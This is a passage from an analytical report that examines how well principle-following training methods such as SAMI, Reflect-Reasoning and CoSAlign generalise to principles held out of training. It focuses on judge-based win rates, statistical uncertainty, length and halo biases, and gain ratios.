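Fränken and colleagues report that, after the third iteration, the trained model without reasoning won 60 per cent of comparisons with the base model on learned principles and 63 per cent on held-out ones. With reasoning, the figures were 68 and 67 per cent. The table also gives results for the two earlier iterations.

| Variant and principles | After 4 steps | After 8 steps | After 12 steps |
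|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning, learned | 54.0% | 59.8% | 60.2% |
| Without reasoning, held-out | 63.0% | 61.0% | 63.4% |
| With reasoning, learned | 67.6% | 63.6% | 68.8% |
| With reasoning, held-out | 56.2% | 71.6% | 67.0% |

After the third iteration, the trained model is ahead in all four conditions, and its lead is about as large on held-out principles as on learned ones. We would expect clearly lower win rates on held-out principles if SAMI mainly taught separate behaviour for each learned principle. Fränken and colleagues conclude that SAMI "generalizes well to diverse principles not seen during training".

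The results from earlier iterations are less consistent. Without reasoning, the win rate on held-out principles is already 63 per cent after four gradient steps, compared with only 54 per cent on learned principles, and eight further steps hardly change it. With reasoning, the order is reversed after the first iteration and reversed again after the second. Differences of a few points could be due to chance with 250 comparisons, so the table is weak evidence about whether longer training helps. It does suggest that performance on held-out principles can improve with little training.

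A win rate of 60.2 per cent in 250 comparisons is 150.5 wins, and several other entries in the table also include half a win, although the judge's instructions do not allow a tie. Perhaps the program counted an unreadable verdict, or a comparison between identical summaries, as half a win for each side.

In an appendix, Fränken and colleagues plot the estimated mutual information and average summary length for both variants. They do not discuss the plots or give the values in the text, so their argument for generalisation relies on the win rates.

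The paper also reports no win rates for individual principles. A combined win rate of 63 per cent could mean a similar improvement on all five held-out principles, or a large one on "sarcastic" and none on "analytical". On average, each held-out principle appears in about 100 of the 250 comparisons, as either its definition or its antithesis. Even with the individual verdicts, separating the principles would take some care, because each constitution has two entries and the judge gives one verdict for both.

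The experiment compares the SAMI-trained model only with the base model. Fränken and colleagues say they mainly wanted to show that SAMI works with larger models and extends to principles outside its training, and they leave a comparison with the instruction-finetuned version, Llama 3 70B Instruct, to future work. The results therefore do not show whether SAMI follows held-out principles better than ordinary instruction finetuning does. A base model can be easy to beat. In the second experiment, the base Mistral 7B won only about a quarter of its comparisons with Mistral 7B Instruct.

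### Three sample summaries

The appendix gives both models' summaries of three posts, all from the variant with reasoning. Fränken and colleagues describe these examples as representative. The examples show that "better aligned with the principles" can mean quite different things.

The first constitution combines "emoji-based" with the antithesis of "scientific". The post is by a college student who likes a girl who doesn't want to date, and who has noticed that her sister seems to like him. The base model's summary is about ten lines of a single emoji, the thinking face. It relies on emojis as heavily as possible but conveys nothing about the post. The trained model writes about a hundred words in the student's own voice, beginning with a greeting to "relationship redditors", and adds sixteen emojis. The language is informal, as the antithesis of "scientific" requires. But the main ideas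 would be just as clear without the emojis, so the summary only partly follows the emoji principle. Almost any judge would still prefer it to the base model's output, because it at least summarises the post.

The second constitution combines "minimalist" with the antithesis of "emoji-based", which is text only. The post's writer started a long relationship at sixteen and has never been single as an adult. The base model produces an ordinary 32-word summary, while the trained model uses twelve words: "Person feels confused after long-term relationship. Wants advice on how to flirt/date." Of the three examples, this is the clearest case of the trained model following a principle more closely. Its summary drops the articles and the subject of the second sentence, much as a person would if asked to use as few words as possible. But it also omits that the writer has never dated as an adult, which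 is arguably the main point of the post, and the principle requires the summary to preserve the core meaning.

In the third example, the constitution combines "empathetic" with "pirate speak", and the writer is lonely after a breakup just before Christmas. Both models write fluent pirate, which Llama 3 70B could already do when prompted. The base model mostly consoles the writer and gives advice, and mentions only a few facts from the post. The trained model also addresses the writer directly, but recounts that the former partner is seeing someone new, that attempts to find "a new crew" have failed, and that everyone else seems to be laughing. Training made the response more of a summary, which could help under almost any constitution.

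All six principles in these samples' constitutions come from the learned part of the list. "Emoji-based" appears twice, once as a definition and once as an antithesis.

 The paper prints no summary written under a held-out principle, so a reader cannot see what the trained model does with "philosophical" or "sarcastic".

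## What the summarisation result can and cannot show

In the variant with reasoning, the SAMI-trained Llama 3 70B won 67 per cent of comparisons on held-out principles. We can conclude that it learned to follow principles in general only if we rule out chance and assume that other principles would have given a similar figure and that the model won because its summaries followed the principles more closely. Chance is a poor explanation of the lead over the base model, but there is only weak evidence for the two assumptions.

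### Chance error in 250 comparisons

If the comparisons are independent, a win rate p from n comparisons has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a win rate of 67 per cent from 250 comparisons, this is 3.0 points, so the result is more than five standard errors above 50 per cent. The win rate of 63.4 per cent in the variant without reasoning is more than four standard errors above 50 per cent. According to this judge, then, the trained model beats the base model on the five held-out principles.

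Fränken and colleagues also say that SAMI generalises well, which implies that held-out principles get most of the benefit that learned ones get. That claim depends on the difference between two win rates, which is noisier than either rate. Without reasoning, the held-out rate is 3.2 points higher than the learned one, with a 95 per cent margin of 8.5 points, so the true gap could be anything from 5 points in favour of learned principles to 12 in favour of held-out ones. With reasoning, the held-out rate is 1.8 points lower, and the range runs from 10 points lower to 6 points higher. The experiment therefore detects no gap but does not exclude a substantial one.

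With 250 comparisons per group, the true gap must be about 12 points for a test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The trained model's whole lead over the base model is 10 to 19 points. If held-out principles lost half the benefit, the experiment would probably not detect the loss in the variant without reasoning, and would have only about a 60 per cent chance of detecting it in the variant with reasoning. Detecting a gap of d takes about 7.85 × 2p(1 − p)/d² comparisons per group, where p is the proportion being compared and 7.85 reflects a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detection. For a true gap of 3 points, that is about 4,000 comparisons per group.

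This uncertainty is more useful when expressed as a gain ratio, which is the improvement on held-out principles divided by the improvement on learned ones. Both improvements are measured from a 50 per cent win rate, which is what the untrained model would score against an equal. With reasoning, the ratio is 17.0/18.8, or 0.90. Fieller's method, a standard way to find the range for a ratio of two uncertain numbers, gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.55 to 1.45. Without reasoning, the ratio is 1.3 and the range is 0.6 to 3.4. Both ranges include complete transfer (a ratio of 1) as well as a loss of more than a third.

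### Five principles as a sample

These margins describe what might happen if Fränken and colleagues tested the same five principles on more posts. A claim about principles in general treats the five as a sample from a larger set, and another five might be easier or harder. The standard error then needs a second source of variation:

SE = √( s²/k + p(1 − p)/(km) )

Here k is the number of principles, m is the number of comparisons for each principle, p is the average win rate, and s is the standard deviation of the true win rate across principles. The first term comes from the choice of principles, and the second from the individual comparisons.

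SAMI's held-out test has k = 5 and m = 50, but s is unknown because the paper gives no win rates for individual principles. If s is 10 points and the average win rate is 63 per cent, about two thirds of principles have true win rates between 53 and 73 per cent, and the standard error is 5.4 points. The standard error would be 3.1 points if all principles had the same true win rate, and 9.5 points if s were 20 points.

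Judging more posts cannot solve this problem, because with five principles and an s of 10 points, the standard error cannot fall below about 4.5 points. Spreading the same 250 comparisons over fifty principles would reduce it to 3.4 points. A similar problem arises when a test samples several answers to the same question and treats them as independent. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, cites a finding that standard errors corrected for such clustering can be more than three times as large as uncorrected ones.

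With s at 10 points, the 95 per cent range for the 63.4 per cent result is about 53 to 74, but this assumes that s is known. A researcher who had to estimate s from the same five principles would use a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96, because five values give a poor estimate of the spread. The range would then be 48 to 78 per cent, which includes the 50 per cent expected by chance. For the variant with reasoning, it would be 52 to 82 per cent. So even the claim that SAMI helps with most principles of this kind is less secure than the claim that it helped with these five.

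The formula simplifies the experiment, since each constitution holds two principles and the judge gives one verdict for both. A better calculation would model how two principles combine and treat a principle and its antithesis as separate instructions. The formula also assumes a random sample of principles, but Claude Opus wrote the whole list and Fränken and colleagues held out the end of it. The calculation could therefore support, at most, a claim about similar principles on similar lists.

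### Generally better summaries

Even if the trained model's win rate held for every principle, we would not know why it wins. It might write better summaries regardless of the constitution, or its advantage might come from the choice of held-out principles or from the judge. Fränken and colleagues could reply that they claim only to strengthen a link that the base model already has, which is a good answer to some of these objections but not to others.

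General improvement is a serious possibility because SAMI's comparison model had only been pretrained. Such models often write poor responses for reasons that have little to do with understanding the request, and very crude changes can improve them. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows this most clearly. It compared several altered versions of the pretrained Llama-2-7B with the same model after ordinary instruction finetuning on 1,030 examples. A language model judged the responses to general requests, with a correction for length.

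| Change to Llama-2-7B | Win rate against the instruction-finetuned version |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Finetuning on the same responses without their instructions | 43.3% |
| Finetuning on maths word problems only | 23.7% |
| Finetuning on poems only | 22.9% |
| Finetuning on chess games only | 2.1% |
| Three hand-written rules, no finetuning | 24.4% |

The model trained on responses alone never saw which response belonged to which instruction, yet it came close to the instruction-finetuned version. The three rules make the response gradually more likely to end, penalise repeated words, and change the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. None of them depends on the request. Hewitt and colleagues also found that the base model gave the right response a higher probability than a response to some other instruction in 80.4 per cent of cases, compared with 77.4 per cent after instruction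 finetuning. The base model could already match responses to instructions, but it lacked a tendency to write acceptable ones.

*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) independently reached a similar result with four newer models, three datasets and human raters. Across the datasets, the raters accepted an average of 90 per cent of the responses from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained only on responses. An even earlier paper, *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023), had raised the same doubt about instruction tuning. According to An and colleagues, it found that models trained with misleading task definitions generalised to new tasks about as well as those trained with correct ones.

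SAMI may likewise have taught Llama 3 mainly to write usable summaries. Suppose the base model's output is unusable in a share f of comparisons, the trained model wins all of those, and each model wins half of the rest. The trained model's win rate is then 50 per cent plus half of f. A held-out win rate of 63.4 per cent would require f to be 27 per cent, and 67 per cent would require 34 per cent. In one of the three sample pairs that Fränken and colleagues call representative, the base model wrote only rows of the same emoji. Three examples cannot establish a failure rate, and this failure is more likely when the constitution calls for emojis, but a rate of about a third is plausible. General improvement would also explain why learned and held-out principles have such similar win rates.

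However, SAMI's loss rewards differences between constitutions and does not directly make fluent text more probable, so its training differs from the finetuning that Hewitt and colleagues studied. The base Llama 3 was also far more competent in its setting than their base model was in theirs, since it won about a third of comparisons or more. A general change beyond readability, such as deeper analysis, would lose points whenever the constitution asked for a superficial summary.

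The most direct evidence against this explanation comes from Govande's *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (2024). He first finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on good responses to a wide range of requests, then trained a copy of that model further with SAMI. When GPT-4 judged how well responses fitted the stated principles, the SAMI model beat the finetuned model in 58 per cent of comparisons. A general improvement should also have appeared when GPT-4 judged overall quality without seeing any principles, but there the win rates between his models were all between 49 and 51 per cent.

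Govande's comparison model had already learned to write proper responses, though, so SAMI had few such failures left to fix. His result suggests that SAMI can improve adherence to principles, not only general quality. It cannot show how much of the 67 per cent came from fixing such failures in a purely pretrained model. Govande also used a stronger model to write the training responses, reported no separate score for held-out principles, and called his results preliminary.

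Saying that training strengthens an existing link does not answer this objection. A model that stops repeating itself is also using an ability it already had, but that ability has nothing to do with the stated principle. Fränken and colleagues would need to show that the gain depends on the constitution.

### Meanings close to learned principles

If the held-out principles are the last five on the published list, several of them closely resemble principles used in training. "Sarcastic" requires biting humour, which overlaps with "humorous". "Analytical" requires a systematic examination of the post, which resembles the structured approach of "scientific" and the questioning attitude of "skeptical". "Satirical" combines elements of "humorous" and "skeptical". The model may have learned fifteen separate behaviours and applied the nearest one to each new principle.

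The pairing of principles makes it hard to rule out that training helped only with principles near the learned ones. Of the 40 possible held-out constitutions, 36 contain "sarcastic", "satirical" or "analytical", or one of their antitheses. The other four, built from "philosophical" and "motivational", would account for about 25 of the 250 comparisons. If training gave no advantage in those 25, the trained model would need to win 68.9 per cent of the rest to reach 67 per cent overall, and its win rate on learned principles was 68.8 per cent. The published figure is therefore almost exactly what we would expect if near principles received the full benefit and far ones none, but we would also expect it if transfer to all five were slightly weaker.

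Hewitt and colleagues give some reason to expect less transfer to cases that differ more from the training data. A model they trained on maths problems used the style and notation of its training data for requests that resembled those problems. For most other requests it wrote ordinary answers, often with only a trace of its training, such as four hash signs and a number at the end. However, that model learned its style from narrow data, whereas SAMI trains a model to change its style according to the prompt, which may transfer more widely.

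Fränken and colleagues' answer is only partly successful here, because it fits two explanations. Training may have strengthened the constitution's general influence, in which case "philosophical" should gain about as much as "sarcastic". Or it may have strengthened fifteen separate links, in which case the gains would stop near the learned principles. Only the first explanation would justify a claim about principles in general.

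### Styles familiar from pretraining

All the held-out principles describe ways of writing that are common in pretraining text. Hewitt and colleagues make the same point about their own tests. For a model finetuned on poems, they write, a recipe was "out-of-distribution to the finetuning, but not to the pretraining".

More recent work looks for such styles inside the models. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) examined seven pairs of base and instruction-finetuned models for a direction, or pattern of internal activity, that corresponds to explaining by analogy. All seven base models had this direction before any instruction finetuning, but it had no effect on the output of the Gemma 2 models, some effect in Llama 3.1 and a large effect in Qwen 2.5.

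The answer from Fränken and colleagues is strongest here, because familiarity alone cannot explain the win rate. The base and trained models share the same pretraining and receive the same principles, so something in the training must have made the difference. SAMI should be able to strengthen a style that the model has already learned but only partly expresses in its output. The analogy result makes this explanation more plausible, although it concerns one rhetorical device and a different generation of Llama.

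Familiarity limits how far the result extends, because SAMI needs at least a weak link between a principle and a response to strengthen. Fränken and colleagues can fairly claim that training helped the model use styles it already knew when given names it had not trained on. But a newly written rule that states an exception or ranks two goals may not match any style the model knows. The held-out test included no such rules, so it provides no evidence about them.

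### Length

GPT-4 tends to prefer longer responses, and Fränken and colleagues did not correct for length in this experiment. Suppose the trained model's summary is longer in 80 per cent of comparisons, and the judge picks the longer of two equally good summaries 65 per cent of the time. The trained model would then win 59 per cent of comparisons without following any principle better. The 80 and 65 per cent are invented, but a length effect of that size would account for most of the lead in the variant without reasoning.

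The evidence on response length is mixed. In the dialogue experiment, SAMI's responses grew longer with training. In the earlier summarisation experiment with principles written by Claude Opus, they grew shorter while the win rates over the base models rose, so SAMI does not need longer summaries to win. But "concise" was one of the two principles in that experiment. Fränken and colleagues say that explicitly asking for concise responses limits SAMI's length bias, and none of the held-out constitutions asks for them. In two of the three samples from the final experiment, the trained model's summary is the shorter one, but the constitutions for those two samples contain only learned principles.

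Length may therefore have contributed to the result, but there is no good evidence that it was the main cause. The average lengths that Fränken and colleagues plotted in their appendix are relevant to this question, unlike the claim about existing links. But correcting for length would require the lengths of both summaries in each pair, because an average can hide a length preference within pairs.

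### The judge's taste

A judge may also reward qualities that the principles do not mention. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, asked GPT-3.5 to rate summaries separately for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency. Its ratings on different criteria mostly agreed with one another much more than human ratings did. Its ratings on one criterion sometimes matched human ratings on a different criterion better than human ratings on the same one. They report similar problems with GPT-4. In the SAMI test, such a judge could call a summary "more analytical" because it reads more smoothly, and would then count a general improvement as better adherence to the principles.

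Human raters have the same weakness, which psychologists call the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it in language models that scored school essays. When the models and two human raters used the same scoring scheme on the same essay sets, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected human rater. Human judges would therefore not necessarily have given a cleaner result. To limit the halo effect, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had its judges consider one criterion at a time, whereas SAMI's judge had to weigh two principles in a single verdict.

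That single verdict may give the two principles very different weights. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) gave judges five criteria with no instruction to favour any of them. Across the models they compared, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with the style score but only 0.11 with the conciseness score. They then altered a strong model's responses. The score fell by 13 per cent when they changed one important fact in each response by hand, and by 96 per cent when another model rewrote the responses in an obnoxiously sarcastic tone.

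Nobody had asked for sarcasm in that test, so the judge had some reason to penalise it. But if the judge still penalises sarcasm somewhat when the constitution calls for it, it could favour the milder summary over the one that follows the principle. This bias could lower SAMI's win rate if training made the summaries more sarcastic, or raise it if training made them more pleasant. We cannot tell which happened without separate win rates for "sarcastic" and its antithesis.

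The judge's taste cannot by itself put the trained model ahead. The same judge reads both summaries in random order, so its preferences affect the result only if the trained model's summaries consistently have more of what the judge likes. Taste is therefore best understood as something that could magnify or hide the other effects. The claim that SAMI strengthens existing links does not resolve the doubt about the judge, because it concerns what the model does rather than how the judge measures it.

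## Other judge-scored experiments with principles kept out of training

Fränken and colleagues tested SAMI on five new summary styles and compared it with a model that had only been pretrained. Three other studies used a wider range of principles and compared their models with models that could already answer requests properly. CoSAlign (2024) trains a model to follow safety rules in its prompt, and Janus (2024) trains one on system messages that describe what a user values. Reflect-Reasoning (2026) reports much higher win rates on held-out principles than SAMI's 63 to 67 per cent.

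### Training a model to revise its own draft

Reflect-Reasoning builds on a technique that needs no training, which this report calls prompted reflection. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect*, prompted a model to answer a request under a constitution, rate its answer from 1 to 5 on each principle, and write a critique and a new version if any rating fell below 3. They found that instruction-finetuned models are better at noticing where a response breaks a principle than at writing a conforming response straight away. Reflect-Reasoning trains a model to go through similar steps in a single output, without the extra prompts, and replaces the ratings with one decision to keep or revise the draft.

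In the first of two training phases, the model learns the format by imitation. It writes a draft, and the larger GPT-4.1 then writes the decision on whether to keep it, the critique and the revised response. Bell and colleagues discarded some of the examples in which GPT-4.1 kept the draft, so that two thirds of the training examples contain a revision.

The second phase uses group relative policy optimisation, a kind of reinforcement learning. The model writes four outputs for the same prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Most of the reward comes from a GPT judge, which compares the revised response with the draft, compares the draft with the untrained model's response, and ranks the four final responses. Without the comparison with the untrained model, the model could earn reward by writing poor drafts that are easy to improve. Other terms reward the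 correct format and penalise outputs longer than 512 tokens.

Bell and colleagues trained five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Many of the prompts come from collections designed to provoke harmful or contentious answers, which makes the principles harder to satisfy by default. Claude Opus 4.8 judged pairs of responses using the constitution, and a tie counted as half a win. On the 16 held-out principles, the trained models won 82.5 to 94.7 per cent of comparisons with their untrained versions, which had the same constitution in the system prompt. They won 66.8 to 86.9 per cent when the untrained versions were prompted to reflect.

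Beating prompted reflection is better evidence that training improved the model than beating a system prompt alone. A model with only a system prompt gets one attempt, so the trained model might beat it just by having a second, whereas prompted reflection also allows a second attempt.

After the imitation phase alone, Tulu 3 8B beat prompted reflection in 64.4 per cent of comparisons. After both phases, it won 86.9 per cent, so imitating a stronger model accounts for about 14 of the 37 percentage points above chance. In another run, the untrained Tulu replaced the GPT judge in the second phase, and the win rate was still 79.7 per cent.

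Bell and colleagues found large gains on held-out principles, but they never scored the trained models on the 125 learned principles, so their study can't show how much smaller these gains are than the gains on learned ones. The label "in-distribution" on one of their charts refers to the held-out principles, which come from the same pool as the learned ones.

### Professional codes from finance, medicine and law

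A second set of tests, of degree 5, used principles from professional codes of ethics and prompts from the same professions. The finance code has 22 principles, the medical code 9 and the legal code 53. The table gives win rates over prompted reflection.

| Model | Held-out general principles | Finance | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 66.8% | 68.1% | 76.4% | 49.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84.5% | 71.8% | 86.3% | not tested |
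| Qwen3.8 27B | 82.2% | 57.2% | 79.8% | 47.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 77.0% | 58.5% | 59.9% | 55.5% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 86.9% | 80.2% | 85.7% | 75.9% |

Tulu kept most of its lead in every domain, while Mistral lost about two thirds of its lead in finance and medicine. Mistral won only 51.5 per cent of comparisons against plain system prompting in finance, which is no better than chance. The smaller Olmo did slightly better in finance and medicine than on the general principles, so a new domain is not always harder.

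Bell and colleagues left law out of their main results because they did not trust the judge's verdicts in that domain. They had cut the list of principles from 53 to 12, since human annotators could not be expected to apply them all, and the verdicts changed drastically. Qwen's win rate over prompted reflection fell from 47 to 12 per cent. This is a good reason to distrust the legal figures. But law also had the weakest results, and the same judge produced the figures for finance and medicine.

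Bell and colleagues also compared the smaller Olmo with a copy trained by constitutional AI, which trains a fixed set of principles into a model. On the held-out general principles, the Reflect-Reasoning model won 77.1 per cent of comparisons when its opponent had the test constitution in its prompt and 76.8 per cent when it did not, so giving the opponent these principles apparently made no difference. In finance, the Reflect-Reasoning model won 78.8 per cent against an opponent without the code but only 59.0 per cent against one with it. One explanation is that the held-out general principles mostly describe how a well-trained assistant behaves anyway, while the finance code contains requirements that a model has to read to know. If so, the finance results are better evidence about following new principles, and there the model has a smaller lead over an opponent that is also given them.

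A judge also rated every response on every principle from 1 to 5 to measure how often models broke a principle outright, which win rates don't measure. A rating of 1 or 2 counted as a violation. On the held-out general principles, training reduced the violation rate by 1.3 to 8.2 percentage points compared with system prompting. Compared with prompted reflection, it reduced the rate by 2.7 to 5.4 points for four of the five models, but not for Qwen.

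In finance and medicine, only Tulu and Mistral had significantly fewer violations than with system prompting. Qwen won 82.9 per cent of the medical comparisons with system prompting, so the judge may have thought its responses fitted the code better. But its violation rate did not change, probably because there were hardly any violations to remove.

### Longer responses and more frequent revision

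The trained models' final responses are on average twice as long as those from prompted reflection (549 tokens against 273), and the trained models also revise more often. To check both factors, Bell and colleagues compared the methods only on prompts where both revised, and then only on the subset where the trained model's response was also no longer than the one from prompted reflection. The last three columns of the table give win rates over prompted reflection on the held-out general principles.

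| Model | Extra length of trained model's responses | Prompted reflection revises | All prompts | Both revise | Both revise, trained response no longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 63% | 46.5% | 66.8% | 55.0% | 45.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 134% | not given | 84.5% | 58.6% | too few |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 163% | 21.0% | 82.2% | 64.6% | too few |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 41% | 98.7% | 77.0% | 76.9% | 73.1% |
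| Tulu 3 8B | 64% | 62.8% | 86.9% | 82.9% | 75.8% |

The result holds for Mistral and Tulu. Mistral revises almost every time under both methods, so its lead must come from better drafts or better revisions. Both models keep most of their lead when their responses are no longer than the opponent's.

The Olmo models, by contrast, win 55.0 and 58.6 per cent of cases when both methods revise, and neither rate is clearly above 50. The smaller Olmo has no lead in the 62 cases where its response is no longer than the other one, although with so few cases the margin of error is 12 points. Most of the Olmo models' advantage, and about half of Qwen's, seems to come from revising drafts that prompted reflection leaves unchanged. The trained models revise in more than 90 per cent of cases, whatever the constitution. Prompting the untrained model to revise every time might have produced much of the same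 gain, but Bell and colleagues did not test this.

The filtered cases are prompts for which the untrained model found fault with its own draft, so they are not a random sample, and the trained model's advantage may be unusually small on them. Even so, the win rates of all five models are not equally good evidence of better reasoning about principles.

Bell and colleagues published no length check for the comparison with system prompting, which gave the highest win rates and has an even greater difference in length. On the held-out principles, Tulu's final responses average 255 tokens, about three times the system-prompted version's 84, and win 94.7 per cent of the time. However, the judge's instructions tell it not to prefer a response for its length.

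### How far human annotators agreed

Bell and colleagues hired 162 people to make some of the same comparisons. On held-out principles, they preferred the trained model to system prompting for all 29 prompts with a clear majority, which strongly confirmed the judge's verdict. They preferred it to prompted reflection by a smaller margin.

| Test | Individual human votes for the trained model | Judge on the same comparisons | Human majorities for the trained model | Judge on the same prompts |
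|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out principles | 69.9% | 83.7% | 76.8% | 83.9% |
| Finance | 56.9% | 85.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Medicine | 69.1% | 89.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% |

Part of the difference in individual votes is noise, because annotators who choose carelessly pull the average towards 50 per cent. Majority votes reduce this noise, but the judge still favours the trained model more than the majority votes do in all three tests. The samples are small, though, with only 15 prompts in finance.

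On the held-out principles, the judge agreed with the human majority in 60.7 per cent of comparisons with prompted reflection. Individual annotators, who could also choose a tie, agreed with the majority of the others only 65.6 per cent of the time. The two final responses are often hard to rank. On a single comparison, the judge seems about as reliable as one more annotator, but its errors tend to favour the trained model, so they do not cancel out over hundreds of comparisons.

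It is unclear which model the human check covered, because a caption names Tulu and the appendix text names the smaller Olmo. Tulu is more likely, since the judge's win rates in the table are close to Tulu's in the main tests and far above Olmo's. If so, the annotators confirmed the result for the model with the strongest lead, and the models for which length and extra revision are the greatest concern had no human check.

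### Near principles and a single constitution

Bell and colleagues divided their principles at random, which avoids the problem of SAMI's split by position. But the pool contains many near-duplicates, and a random split puts some of them on each side. For example, a held-out principle favouring responses that are "as reliable, honest, and close to the truth as possible" closely matches a learned one favouring responses that are "as truthful as possible". A held-out principle against racism and sexism has a learned counterpart against hatred and bigotry, and the held-out "friendly" is close to the learned "courteous". These principles are nearer to new wordings of learned principles (degree 2) than to new principles. Others, such as seeking consent before storing a user's information, are less similar to the learned ones. But the judge gives one verdict on the whole constitution, so there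 are no separate win rates for near and far principles.

The average prompt lengths suggest that every test prompt contained all 16 held-out principles. If so, the main win rates come from a single constitution. The finance and medical tests also have one constitution each. The trained models could then do well by being careful and thorough under any constitution, and the win rates would not distinguish this from conditional following.

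One of the safety checks in the appendix comes closer to a test with antitheses. It uses BBQ, a benchmark of questions about people described in a short text. In half of the items, the text does not contain the answer, so "unknown" is correct. Bell and colleagues gave a model one of two opposite constitutions. One told it to avoid stereotypes and to answer "unknown" when the text does not contain the answer, while the other told it to rely on stereotypes and to choose a person even then.

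| Model and constitution | Correct when the text lacks the answer | Correct when the text contains the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, none | 25.7% | 86.9% |
| Untrained, avoid stereotypes | 92.4% | 48.8% |
| Untrained, rely on stereotypes | 4.5% | 89.4% |
| Trained, none | 45.1% | 80.0% |
| Trained, avoid stereotypes | 97.0% | 5.4% |
| Trained, rely on stereotypes | 98.2% | 10.8% |

The untrained model answered differently under the two constitutions, while the trained model behaved almost identically under both. When the text lacked the answer, the trained model nearly always answered "unknown", even though one constitution told it to choose a person. Most developers would welcome this refusal to stereotype, but the model also did badly when the text contained the answer, even under the constitution that told it to base its answers on the context. Adding a constitution changed its output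 a lot, but what the constitution required made very little difference.

Bell and colleagues present these results as evidence that training does not increase bias, and they note that the trained model answers "unknown" more often. The results come from one benchmark with an unusual kind of question, and the principles in one of the constitutions conflict with safety training. They do not cancel the gains elsewhere, but they do show that a model with high win rates on held-out principles can become less sensitive to the wording of a new constitution, which is the opposite of what the training is meant to teach.

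### The gain ratio in CoSAlign

In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) scored learned and held-out rules in the same way before and after training, a comparison missing from Reflect-Reasoning. Their method, CoSAlign, trains a model to obey a safety configuration, a text in the system prompt that states what kinds of risky content are allowed. A game studio might allow violence, for example, but no sexual content. Zhang and colleagues divided risky content into eight categories and kept three out of training: weapons, drugs and sexual content.

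The test has eight configurations, three of them unseen, and 3,200 prompts. For each configuration, some prompts ask for allowed content, some for disallowed content and some for a mixture. A GPT-4o judge gives every response a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1 and a safety score f, which is 1 if the response obeys the configuration and −1 if it does not. The overall score is the average of h × f. Refusals have a helpfulness of 0, so a model that always refuses scores 0 overall. A model that always complies loses points on the disallowed prompts, because its helpful responses there break the configuration.

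Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the configuration in its prompt but no further training, scored 0.182 on seen configurations and 0.091 on unseen ones. Training raised the scores to 0.408 and 0.293. The gain ratio, which is the improvement on unseen configurations divided by the improvement on seen ones, is (0.293 − 0.091) / (0.408 − 0.182) = 0.202 / 0.226, or about 0.89.

The unseen configurations were harder for this model from the start. Before training, its score on them was half its score on the seen ones. After training, it was 72 per cent of the seen score, but the remaining gap does not show that more than a quarter of the benefit failed to transfer. Relative growth can mislead in the other direction. The unseen score more than tripled while the seen score rose by a factor of 2.2, which could make it look as if training helped more with unseen configurations.

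The gain ratio has weaknesses too. It treats an improvement from 0.1 to 0.2 as equal to one from 0.3 to 0.4, which may be wrong if the scores have different ceilings. It is also unstable when the improvement on learned principles is small. The table shows the usual range and one extreme case, calculated from the published scores. Full training means finetuning on good responses and then direct preference optimisation.

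| Model and training | Seen configurations | Unseen configurations | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, full training | 0.182 → 0.408 | 0.091 → 0.293 | 0.89 |
| Another finetuned Llama 3.1 8B, full training | 0.165 → 0.352 | 0.108 → 0.236 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o, finetuning only | 0.264 → 0.361 | 0.212 → 0.288 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o mini, finetuning only | 0.275 → 0.376 | 0.212 → 0.289 | 0.76 |
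| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, finetuning only | 0.182 → 0.238 | 0.091 → 0.189 | 1.75 |

The ratio of 1.75 does not show that held-out rules benefit more, because it comes from dividing by an improvement of only 0.056. The other four ratios suggest that between two thirds and nine tenths of the gain transfers. If each configuration has 400 prompts, sampling error alone gives the ratio of 0.89 a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.7 to 1.1. This range leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of held-out categories, and there are only three of these, even fewer than SAMI's five principles.

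The Llama model lost some of the benefit on unseen configurations because helpful but unsafe responses increased more there. Training raised the share of responses that were both helpful and safe by almost the same amount on seen and unseen configurations (28.3 and 28.1 points), but it raised the share that were helpful and unsafe by 3.2 points on seen configurations and 5.1 on unseen ones. The model learned to use new permissions about as well as familiar ones, but it was worse at staying within them.

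These configurations, like those used in training, come from templates that list the allowed categories, so an unseen one is a familiar kind of sentence with a new category in it. For a smaller test, specialists wrote five detailed policies, closer to what a real organisation might write, with 40 prompts each. One policy allows blood and dead bodies in a game but no severed limbs. Human raters scored the responses. The trained Llama scored 0.597, compared with 0.402 for the best automatic alternative, which filtered a different Llama model's responses. We cannot calculate a gain ratio because the two systems started from different models. The trained model's unsafe responses were most common for the 21 prompts that a policy allowed only in part, which suggests that exceptions within a rule remained difficult.

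### What varied system messages add

Lee and colleagues made Janus by finetuning Mistral 7B on their 197,000 system messages and the response written for each. For the test, they took 315 instructions from five existing benchmarks and wrote three new system messages for each. Human annotators removed poor examples, leaving 921.

Human raters found Janus at least as good as Mistral 7B Instruct in 75.2 per cent of comparisons, GPT-3.5 Turbo in 72.4 per cent and GPT-4 in 66.4 per cent. These figures are higher than standard win rates would be, because they count a tie between two good responses as a full win. GPT-4 Turbo, as judge, gave Janus an average score of 4.17 out of 5, GPT-4 4.10 and Mistral 7B Instruct 3.93. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the responses that Janus was trained on, and it may favour responses that resemble its own.

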